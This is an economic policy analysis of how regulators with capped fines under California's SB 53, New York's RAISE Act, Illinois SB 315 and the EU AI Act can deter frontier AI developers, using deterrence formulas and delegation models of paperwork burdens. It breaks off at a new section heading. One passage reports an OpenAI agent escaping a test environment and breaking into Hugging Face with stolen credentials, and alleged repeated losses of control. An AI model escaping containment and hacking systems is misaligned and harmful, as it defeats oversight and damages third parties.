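# How regulators with capped fines can influence frontier AI developers

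## Why capped fines may not deter a frontier AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, hold conversations and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that requires these companies to manage the gravest risks of their models and to give the authorities information about them. The state laws cap fines at only $1 million to $3 million per violation, regardless of how much the company gained from the violation or how much harm it caused.

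The largest developers take in billions of dollars a quarter, so one might choose to pay a capped fine rather than comply. Regulators of reactors, banks, airlines and factories have long used other tools alongside fines, including reporting duties, reviews, audits, closer inspection and limits on what a firm may operate. How much an AI regulator needs these tools depends on how far its fines fall short of deterring violations.

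### Who the laws cover and which harms they address

The three state laws share most of their definitions. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

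The harm at issue is "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, models that evade human control, and models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

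An incident in July 2026 made loss of control less hypothetical. OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. In its later complaint, California cites attacks on power grids and hospitals as a future danger, so the incident itself seems to have been well below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

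A large developer in California must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents. Most importantly, it must follow its own framework. The legislature wrote few technical standards, so the state can instead hold the company to its published promises.

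In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General brings any lawsuit. New York has set up an office called DIGIT inside its Department of Financial Services to run its law, and the Attorney General sues for penalties. In Illinois, the emergency management agency receives the reports. In Europe, the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

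### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
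| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York bill) | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Proposed |

The state figures are maximums, and the actual fine depends on how severe the violation was. All three states can fine a developer for a missing document, a misleading statement about risk, an unreported incident, or a breach of its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also penalizes failure to commission a yearly outside audit. It bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the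 same daily penalty for filing failures in New York. A federal law could displace all three state regimes.

Legislators considered much larger fines. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 began with a maximum of $10 million, which amendments cut to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's bill allowed penalties of up to $30 million when it passed both chambers in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, but negotiations with the governor removed most of that. When Illinois enacted its law in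 July 2026, Attorney General Kwame Raoul called it a beginning step and conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

Under RAISE Act 2.0, by contrast, penalties for a repeat violation could reach $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS, a payments and technology news service. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue.

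The maximum European fine, by contrast, grows with the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* puts it at 3% of turnover, and the €15 million alternative matters only for a provider with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for obstructing an investigation, such as by refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model, as well as for breaching the substantive rules.

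### Enforcement so far

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, European enforcement has begun with formal requests for information, which the AI Office first sent on August 29, 2026. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

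In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. SB 53 punishes this kind of breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, but the suit's two claims rest on older law, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The complaint requests penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

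Those penalties are tiny unless the court counts violations broadly. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of the two named defendants were penalized once for each of 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000. The more serious remedies sought are an order to change how the company works and disgorgement, the giving up of profits gained through the misconduct. OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

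Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) observes that state attorneys general who have acted over AI harms have generally relied on older, broad consumer protection statutes. That may change in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect and a new unit in the New York Attorney General's office starts enforcing the RAISE Act. Officials with small fines are already seeking other remedies. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work until it accepts outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

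### When a fine deters

The basic economic account of deterrence compares two sums of money. Let g be what the company gains from a violation, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator discovers the violation, proves it and collects. The company expects to lose p × F by breaking the rule. If it cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the fine deters the violation only if

p × F ≥ g.

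When the expected fine is smaller than the gain, the difference, g − p × F, is the deterrence gap.

Take a developer that has promised in its framework to finish a risk assessment before every release. A rival is about to launch a competing model, and the developer can release two weeks sooner by skipping the assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that the head start is worth $20 million in profit and that the state has a 50% chance of catching the omission. With F at $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000 and the deterrence gap is $19.5 million.

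Better detection barely helps here. Even if the state were certain to catch the company, the expected fine would rise only to $1 million, which is $19 million less than the gain from the violation. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least g/p, or $40 million, to deter the company. When the gain exceeds the cap, hiring more investigators cannot raise the expected fine enough to match it, because the probability of detection, p, cannot be greater than 1.

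One way around the cap within penalty law is to count more violations. SB 53 caps the fine per violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court found 40 violations in the example, the expected fine would rise to $20 million, just enough to deter the developer. Deterrence would then depend heavily on how the court counts. RAISE Act 2.0 would settle the question by fining developers for each day of a violation.

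The other option is disgorgement, which takes the gain away, as California asks the court to do with OpenAI. If a company that is caught must pay the fine and also surrender its gain, g, the condition for deterrence becomes p × (F + g) ≥ g. In the example, with a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of being caught, the company expects to lose $10.5 million. This shrinks the gap between its gain and its expected loss to $9.5 million, and the gap closes once the chance of being caught reaches about 95%. Disgorgement makes detection worth funding again, but the state has to show how much profit came from the misconduct, which can be hard when the benefit was a two-week lead over a rival.

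The condition leaves out other reasons to comply. A company that breaks a safety law may lose customers, investors or staff, and it may face other lawsuits. Its managers may also want to obey the law. So a company may comply even when there is a deterrence gap, though the fine alone would not make it do so.

### How the caps compare with a developer's revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. The table below compares each maximum fine with that revenue and with the invented $20 million violation.

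| Maximum fine | Time Anthropic took to earn it | Deterrence gap at even odds | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 8 minutes | $19.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | 23 minutes | $18.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| $30 million (RAISE Act 2.0, first violation, 30 days) | 4 hours | $5 million | 67% |
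| $90 million (RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation, 30 days) | 12 hours | None | 22% |
| 3% of a year's turnover (EU), about $2 billion at this rate | 11 days | None | 1% |

Deterrence depends on how much more profit a company makes by breaking a particular rule than by obeying it. The second column doesn't measure that gain, because revenue is not profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. For many rules the gain is small. A company that posts an updated framework a week late saves perhaps a few days of a lawyer's time, so a possible $1 million fine is ample. Capped fines may be too small when a company must meet a duty before a release. Two weeks of revenue at Anthropic's rate is about $2.6 billion, and the $20 million in the example is less than 1% of that. Some violations would plausibly be worth more than $20 million, but nobody outside the companies knows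 how many.

A fixed cap also weakens as companies grow. For a developer just over the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17.5 hours' worth. For one earning at Anthropic's rate, it is about 0.0015%. A proportional cap grows with revenue, but it lags because Article 101 uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion at an annual rate. A 3% cap on that would be $168 million, which is less than one day of the company's revenue a year later. The table's figure of eleven days therefore overstates the cap for a firm growing that fast.

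The European cap is large enough that deterrence there is probably limited by the probability of a fine, p, rather than its size. Days before the Commission's powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. p also depends on the Commission's willingness to fine. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump had threatened retaliation after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. More staff and greater willingness to fine would strengthen deterrence in the EU, but in California they would do so only for violations worth less than $1 million to the developer.

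### What a procedure can do that a fine cannot

Besides setting fines, SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A procedure like this can have three separate effects.

A required procedure can give the regulator information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, treats this as the law's main purpose, because the companies hold most of the technical knowledge and the state needs evidence before it can write better rules. A procedure can also make the developer take care. Somebody at the company has to assess the risk before anyone can summarize it, and that person may find a fault that the company then fixes, even if no official reads the summary.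 Finally, engineers and lawyers spend hours on the summary, a release may wait for a signature, and the company has to disclose sensitive facts. Together, this staff time, delay and disclosure make up the procedural cost.

A requirement can have one of these effects without the others. An outside audit of a very careful company may give the state a great deal of information without changing how the company behaves. A checklist that nobody at the agency reads may still help catch an engineer's mistake. A form that repeats facts the agency already has, and that staff fill in by copying last quarter's answers, takes up staff time without producing information or safety. Economists call this kind of pure burden "money burning", because nobody receives what the company loses. A fine at least transfers money to someone else; in Illinois it goes into a fund of the Attorney General.

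Procedural cost matters for deterrence because the cap on fines does not limit it. Write C for the additional procedural cost that a company bears after the regulator catches a violation, such as a more demanding review of its next model. The condition becomes

p × (F + C) ≥ g.

In the running example, C would have to be $39 million. The company would lose roughly that much if the review delayed its next release by four weeks and each week of delay cost as much as a week of head start was worth. A state that cannot fine a company $40 million might still be able to impose a delay that costs the company that much, if the law allows it.

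C includes only costs that depend on the violation. If every developer must file the same report, a company bears the cost of filing whether or not it breaks the rules, so that cost does not affect the comparison. A uniform procedure is therefore justified only by the information or care it produces. Information can help deterrence by raising p, but as the example showed, a higher p does little once the gain exceeds the cap. Under the state laws, information would have to work mostly through other routes, such as a lawsuit under an older statute or pressure from customers.

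The condition does not depend on whether the extra procedure is useful. A pointless review and a thorough one deter equally well if they cost the company the same and follow the same violations. The pointless one wastes C every time the regulator imposes it, including on companies that an investigation wrongly implicates.

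## The economic model of paperwork as an incentive

A fine transfers money, while a pure burden uses it up. Economists first studied this difference to compare fines with prison and later to explain why organizations demand so much paperwork. Their models help show when a regulator with capped fines should add a pure burden and how large it should be.

### Why fines come first

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) explains that a fine causes no social loss because the rest of society receives the money the offender pays. A prison term hurts the offender without giving anyone else a matching benefit. Becker grouped queues and other forms of waiting with prison, and a month's wait for a permit belongs in the same group.

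Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argued for replacing wasteful penalties with equivalent fines where possible. Suppose a state catches a developer in a second violation, for which the maximum fine is $3 million. Officials plan to fine the company $1 million and order a pointless review that costs it $2 million. If they dropped the review and raised the fine to $3 million, the developer would lose the same amount and be deterred equally well, but nobody would waste $2 million of work. Officials can keep making this trade until the fine reaches its cap. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, likewise concluded that the state should use the fine to its maximum feasible extent before possibly adding a prison term.

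In most of this work, the maximum fine is whatever the offender owns. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) gives the example of a polluter who causes $10,000 of harm, has a 50% chance of being caught, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The best fine is $23,000, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection, plus the cost of imposing the fine. A polluter who owns only $15,000 would expect to pay $7,500, but the pollution costs society $11,500 on average, including enforcement. The state should then fine the polluter the full $15,000, though even that deters too little.

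A frontier developer could pay far more than $1 million. The cap on its fines comes from a statute, which a legislature can amend. So the theory supports raising the cap first, and using wasteful procedures only while the cap is too low.

Even then, adding a burden may be a mistake. Suppose ten developers could each gain $20 million by skipping a risk assessment, and the state catches half of all violators and fines them $1 million. If the state also orders violators it catches to undergo a pointless review that costs $10 million, each developer expects to lose $5.5 million by skipping the assessment. All ten still skip it, and the five that get caught waste a total of $50 million on reviews. If the review cost $39 million, the expected loss would rise to $20 million, so all ten developers would comply and none would have to undergo the review.

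A moderate burden can therefore be worse than either none or a very large one. *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, 2021) credits *A note on the optimal use of nonmonetary sanctions* (Kaplow, 1990) with the observation that the best prison term may be either zero or the maximum. The 2021 paper proves that this holds when the state can observe wealth and the gains from offending follow a distribution with a rising "hazard rate", meaning that as the expected penalty rises, a further small increase deters a growing share of the remaining offenders. Bell-shaped distributions such as the normal have this property. Some distributions with a long tail of very large gains, such as the Pareto, do not, so an intermediate sanction can be best for them. Nobody has published the distribution of gains from breaking AI safety rules, so it is unclear which case applies.

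D'Antoni and colleagues also found that fines and costly sanctions often work as complements. A very low cap on fines can therefore make procedures useless too. In the running example, suppose the law limits the delay a regulator can impose, so that a review can cost the developer at most $30 million. With a $1 million fine and even odds of being caught, the developer expects to lose $15.5 million by skipping the assessment. That is too little to deter it, so the state should not impose a pointless review. With a $10 million fine, the original maximum in California's SB 53, the expected loss would reach $20 million, enough to make the review worth threatening.

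This reasoning depends on the state punishing only actual violators. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, showed that with perfect information, courts would never need to impose a costly sanction, because everyone the threat could deter would obey. Real courts make mistakes, so they impose some of these sanctions, and someone bears the cost.

Economists have found some exceptions to the rule of using the maximum fine first. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, found that a lower fine can be better when those who might pay it dislike risk. Risk aversion hardly matters for a company that earns $1 million in eight minutes. A more relevant exception involves rewards that have value of their own. Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025), in *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, studied employers who can offer both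 bonuses and promotions. They found that the best scheme withholds promotions after failure, gives extra ones after success, and adds a cash bonus only in some cases. A small change in who gets promoted probably does the firm little harm. By the same logic, a regulator who slightly delays a permission may do less damage than one who orders a useless report.

### A model with private information

This analysis has so far treated a violation as a yes-or-no choice, but many decisions about a frontier model are matters of degree, such as how many people get access, which tools the model can use, and how long it can act without supervision. The developer has tested the model and knows more than the regulator about how far these permissions can safely extend.

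Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, analyzed a delegation model in which an uninformed "principal" sets the rules and an informed "agent" with different aims then chooses within them. In their main example, an employer requires paperwork from an employee. For instance, a manager who always wants too large a budget might have to fill out more forms to request a larger one. The same mathematics can describe a regulator and a frontier developer.

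Let θ be how far a particular release can safely go, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer knows θ. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer chooses an action y, how far the release actually goes. The regulator wants y = θ, while the developer wants y = θ + b, because it earns revenue from going further and bears only part of the harm. The constant b is the developer's bias.

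The regulator attaches a burden m(y), which can be zero but not negative, to each action. There may also be a payment t(y) from the regulator to the developer, which is negative if the developer pays a fine. The two parties' losses are:

regulator: A(y − θ)²

developer: (y − θ − b)² + m(y) − t(y)

Squaring means small departures from a party's preferred action matter little and large ones matter a lot. The number A measures, in money, how much a departure matters to the regulator relative to the developer.

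The regulator's scheme has to meet three conditions:

1. The *incentive constraint*: for every θ, the developer must do at least as well with the action the regulator intends for it as with any other action on offer.
2. The *participation constraint*: on average over θ, the developer must do at least as well under the scheme as it would by leaving.
3. The *minimum-transfer constraint*: t(y) must never fall below some floor. For an employer, the floor might be the minimum wage.

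A maximum fine F is a floor of this kind, because it requires t(y) ≥ −F. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Ambrus and Egorov wrote that the floor could be "the maximal amount of fee" that the principal can impose. Lowering the cap on fines raises the floor toward zero, just as raising the minimum wage raises an employer's floor.

### The charge that aligns the developer

Suppose first that the regulator wants y = θ in every case. Let c(y) be the total charge on a release, which is the fine plus the burden. The developer chooses the y that minimizes (y − θ − b)² + c(y), so at that point

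2(y − θ − b) + c′(y) = 0,

where c′(y) is the rate at which the charge rises with y. To make the developer choose y = θ, the regulator needs c′(y) = 2b. If the charge starts from zero at y = 0, the whole schedule is

c(y) = 2by.

With b = 0.2, the charge is 0.4y. Take a model that can safely go as far as 0.5, so the developer would like 0.7. Its options look like this:

| Release, y | Loss from missing 0.7 | Charge, 0.4y | Total |
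|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The developer does best by choosing 0.5, the value the regulator wants, even though the regulator doesn't know θ. The regulator can then infer θ from the developer's choice.

Every release carries a charge, even the safe one (0.20), whereas the penalties discussed above fall only on violators. A release that goes further carries a larger charge. This increase changes the developer's behavior, which a flat fee on all releases would not do.

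If the regulator cannot use fines, the entire charge has to be burden, so m(θ) = 2bθ. The burden is then b on average, or 0.2 in the example. (A working-paper version prints θb, half this amount, which would lead the developer to stop at θ + b/2. It also doesn't fit the totals in the Ambrus and Egorov (2015) supplementary appendix. There the developer's average loss under full alignment is b + b², of which b² comes from giving up its preferred action and b must come from the burden.)

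### Splitting the charge between fines and burdens

If the regulator can also impose fines, it should collect as much of the charge as possible in money. The appendix proves the matching result for its own model, in which the best scheme never combines a burden with a payment above the minimum. The proof is a version of Shavell's swap. If a developer faces a burden while the fine is below its cap, the regulator can reduce the burden slightly and raise the fine by the same amount, which reduces waste without changing the developer's choices.

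With b = 0.2 and a maximum fine of 0.15, the fine covers the whole charge up to y = 0.375. Above that, the paperwork burden makes up the remaining 0.4y − 0.15. The waste averages about 0.078 over all releases. For any cap F between zero and 2b, the average waste is (2b − F)²/(4b).

| Maximum fine, F | Burden starts at y = | Burden at y = 1 | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
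| 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.078 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0.40 | Never | 0 | 0 |

The first increases in the cap remove the most waste, because they replace burden on nearly every release, while later increases affect only the releases that go furthest. A cap of 0.20, half the largest charge, removes three quarters of the waste.

If one unit in the model is $100 million, the furthest release needs a charge of $40 million, and the average waste without fines is $20 million per release. A $1 million cap on fines lowers that average to $19 million, and a $3 million cap lowers it to about $17 million. The existing state caps would therefore reduce waste very little in a scheme this size.

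In practice they would save even less. The model's "fine" is really a fee that rises with the reach of a release, and careful developers pay it too, but the state laws allow fines only for violations. If a release breaks no rule, the maximum fine is zero, and the whole charge would have to take the form of paperwork burden unless the legislature created a fee.

### When the regulator counts the waste

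In the example with no fines, full alignment wastes 0.2 on paperwork on average, and the developer loses another 0.04 by giving up its preferred action. An employer would end up paying for both losses, because an employee who expects them demands a higher salary before accepting the job (the participation constraint).

Suppose now that the regulator bears these costs as an employer would, that it weighs the action twice as heavily as the developer does (A = 2), and that it cannot vary fines with the action. It wants to minimize the average of

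2(y − θ)² + (y − θ − b)² + m(y).

The difficulty is that a burden on one release affects all the more ambitious ones. To hold a developer back slightly at some θ, the regulator has to make every further release more costly as well, or the developer will simply move on to one of those. A share 1 − θ of models lies above θ, so holding back a developer with a low θ imposes costs on many others. The regulator's gain from a small reduction in y is proportional to A(y − θ), while the extra cost above is proportional to 1 − θ. Setting them equal gives

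y − θ = (1 − θ)/A.

The regulator should let the developer exceed the safe point, θ, by up to (1 − θ)/A. This allowance is zero at θ = 1, because there are no further models for the cost to apply to, and it grows as θ falls. A developer never wants to exceed θ by more than b, so the regulator should leave the developer alone wherever (1 − θ)/A is larger than b.

With A = 2 and b = 0.2, the developer is free to choose as long as θ is at most 0.6, which means releases up to y = 0.8. For higher θ the regulator wants y = (1 + θ)/2. The developer will choose that only if the burden rises at the rate 2(θ + b − y), which works out to 2(y − 0.8). The burden is therefore

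m(y) = 0 up to y = 0.8, and (y − 0.8)² above it.

For example, a developer with θ = 0.8 would like to release at 1.0, where the burden is 0.04. It chooses 0.9 instead, losing 0.01 from the smaller release and 0.01 from the burden.

This scheme imposes a far smaller burden than full alignment requires. The table compares the scheme with other rules, using the same A and b. Each figure is an average over all releases.

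| Rule | Regulator's loss from the action | Developer's loss from the action | Burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Best plain limit, y ≤ 0.933 | 0.064 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Burden of (y − 0.8)² above 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.069 |
| Full alignment through burden | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.240 |

Full alignment is three times as costly as having no rule. The optimal burden is only slightly better than a plain limit, which achieves about 89% of the improvement. A limit is much easier to write and enforce, so a regulator facing these numbers might reasonably choose it.

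If A is 1 or less, the best rule is a plain limit with no burden. As A rises above 1, the burden starts earlier and grows larger. At A = 4, it starts at y = 0.4, and the average waste is 0.032, six times as much as at A = 2. As A becomes very large, the scheme approaches full alignment.

In the 2009 draft, Ambrus and Egorov gave a government as an example of a principal with a high A, since its decisions affect many citizens while the agent may gain only a small private benefit. Decisions about frontier AI also affect many citizens, but the developer's private benefit may be huge too, and A depends on the ratio between the two stakes. An official cannot assume that A is high just because the possible harm is catastrophic, since A also depends on how likely the harm is and what the developer loses by holding back.

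The burden also doesn't always rise with the action. The appendix gives an example with b = 0.05 in which θ is almost always in the bottom or top third of the range. The best scheme raises the burden through the bottom third and then drops it to zero at y = 0.454. A developer with θ = 0.35 would ideally choose 0.40 but goes to 0.454 to escape the burden, which is further than either side wants. The regulator accepts this because such models are rare, and dropping the burden to zero spares all the models in the top third from it. A regulator that knew releases came in two distinct clusters might likewise do better with separate rules for each. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives more general sufficient conditions for an optimal scheme to include burdens, and for a plain cap to be best when burdens are unavailable.

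### How tighter limits on money lead to more paperwork

Ambrus and Egorov predict in their 2015 working paper that burdens become more likely as the minimum payment rises relative to what the agent could get elsewhere. For example, if a higher legal minimum wage prevents an employer from motivating workers by paying less for some choices, the employer may add unpleasant procedures instead. The workers can end up no better off, because the burden of the procedures offsets the gain from the higher wage.

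A lower cap on fines affects a regulator in the same way that a higher minimum wage affects an employer. A developer that lobbies for a lower cap might therefore face more required procedures. This prediction assumes that the regulator keeps pursuing the same goal with its remaining tools, but a weak regulator might accept less compliance instead. The prediction also doesn't show that California's legislature added reporting duties because it had cut the maximum fine to $1 million.

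The exact results depend on how the floor compares with the agent's alternative. With A = 2 and b = 0.2:

- If the alternative is better than the minimum payment by at least 0.116, the employer uses only money, and the employee exceeds θ by about 0.067.
- If the minimum payment is better than the alternative by more than 0.24, the employer pays the minimum for every action and uses burdens to get y = θ.
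- In between, the employer may pay extra for low actions and attach burdens to high ones, depending on the numbers.

The 0.24 is the agent's total loss under full alignment. An agent with that much to spare will accept the whole burden and stay, so the employer doesn't have to compensate it.

### How well a regulator fits the model

A regulator doesn't pay the developer a salary, so it doesn't have to offer more money to keep the developer in place when procedures become more burdensome. The participation constraint still exists, because a company can move to another jurisdiction, withdraw a product or stop developing frontier models. But a large developer would lose a great deal by doing any of these, so the constraint probably has no effect until the burden becomes very heavy.

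A regulator that doesn't bear the cost of wasteful paperwork will tend to impose too much of it. On the $100 million scale used above, full alignment with no fines costs the developer an average of $24 million per release. If leaving would cost the developer more than that, it stays, and a regulator that looks only at safety would impose the full burden. Society would then lose $24 million to prevent a loss of $8 million. Full alignment through burden alone would be better than no rule only if A were above 6, and even then a smaller burden would be better.

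Raising the cap on fines would help only if the regulator used the fines as an incentive. An employer keeps any money it doesn't pay, so it pays the minimum for every action when the employee has a lot to lose by leaving. A regulator that also valued revenue would collect the maximum fine from every developer, cautious or not. The fine would then no longer affect the choice of y, so the regulator would still need the whole burden of 0.4y. The savings in the table of fine caps require a regulator that charges little for cautious releases and doesn't profit from fines.

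The economic model also assumes that the regulator can observe y. The regulator can see how many people have access to a public AI model and which tools the AI model can use. It has more difficulty observing how a company uses an AI model internally, and a burden on public releases could push a developer toward internal use. The regulator must also have some idea of b to set the charge. If it underestimates b, the developer will still go too far, and if it overestimates b, the charge will hold back safe releases.

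Delay is probably the most powerful burden on a frontier developer, but the economic model leaves out two of its effects. Customers lose the use of a product while they wait, which adds to the social cost. If a rival releases its own AI model in the meantime, it gains sales that the delayed company loses, so part of the developer's loss is a transfer rather than a social cost. The social cost of a delay can be higher or lower than its cost to the developer, depending on which effect is larger.

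The model also assumes that the regulator and the developer interact only once. A regulator that deals with the same company for years can adjust the paperwork to the company's record, so that a careful developer faces less of it.

The assumption that money is mostly unavailable fits regulation quite well. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) pointed out in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* that regulators can often accept or reject a company's proposal but cannot pay it more for a better one. In their main model, the company examines a fixed number of proposals and shows the regulator only one. If the regulator commits to accept any proposal above a suitable quality threshold, it gets on average at least half of what it would have got by examining the same proposals itself and picking the best, however much the company's interests differ from its own.

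This result supports simple limits for a different reason than the table above. The regulator doesn't need to know how much each proposal is worth to the company, but it does need to know how many options the company examined and to judge the quality of the proposal it receives. A new AI regulator may struggle to judge quality, and a company can make this harder by describing a release as safer than it is. The guarantee of one half is also inadequate if the missing half includes a catastrophe.

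### Requirements that produce something

To keep the mathematics simple, Ambrus and Egorov assumed that burdens were pure waste. In the 2009 draft they noted that their qualitative conclusions still hold if the principal benefits somewhat from the activity, as long as that benefit is smaller than the burden on the agent. So when two procedures give a developer the same incentive, the regulator should choose the one that also produces information or improves safety, because that benefit offsets part of the burden.

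*Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (Zou, October 2026) studies a requirement of this partly useful kind. In its model, a monopolist knows its production cost, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator can require the company to install a minimum capacity, such as a number of airline seats or hotel rooms, but cannot tell it how much of that capacity to use. Neither side pays the other.

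The capacity requirement works because a company can't recover the cost of installing capacity. A company that freely chooses its capacity considers that cost as well as the cost of production. Once it has installed the required capacity, it considers only the cost of production, so it produces more.

A simple case shows how different companies respond. Suppose the price is 12 − q when a company sells q units, and installing capacity k costs k²/2. The regulator requires a capacity of at least 3.5, a figure chosen here for illustration.

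| Production cost per unit | Output without the rule | Capacity under the rule | Output under the rule | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

The cheapest producer already exceeds the minimum, so the rule doesn't affect it. The producer with mid-range costs expands and uses everything it builds. The most expensive producer builds capacity that it knows it won't fully use, but its output still rises by half.

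Zou proved that, under certain conditions on demand and the distribution of costs, a single minimum of this kind is the best rule available, even when it leaves some capacity idle. The regulator would like to avoid this waste by giving the high-cost company a lower minimum, but it cannot tell which companies have high costs, and other companies could choose the lower minimum too. It therefore accepts some idle capacity in order to get more output from the rest. Zou also found that the best rule can leave some capacity idle when the regulator can pay subsidies for capacity or charge a common entry fee.

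A comparable rule for frontier AI would require a developer to maintain a set amount of staff and computing power for safety testing. An official can count testers and computers more easily than judge whether the developer tested a model thoroughly. Once the developer has paid for them, each additional test costs less, so it will probably run more tests. Developers whose models need little testing would leave some of this capacity idle, and an auditor who saw only the idle machines might wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

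The comparison works only if a developer with the capacity to run more safety tests finds them worth running. Zou's monopolist produces more because it can sell what it makes. But a safety test may reveal a problem that delays a profitable release, and a company that fears this could leave its testers idle, no matter how many it is required to employ.

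## Closer scrutiny after a violation

A small fine can have more effect when the regulator treats a company according to its record. Economists worked out how much more while trying to explain why American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, though penalties were rare and small. In Connecticut, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year, imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and charged $221 on average, according to Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. If firms had simply compared the expected fine with the cost of complying, hardly any would have complied.

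Bad data may explain part of the puzzle. Agencies usually count a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. But even if the puzzle was exaggerated, the leading explanation is useful to a regulator with capped fines.

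### Two groups of firms

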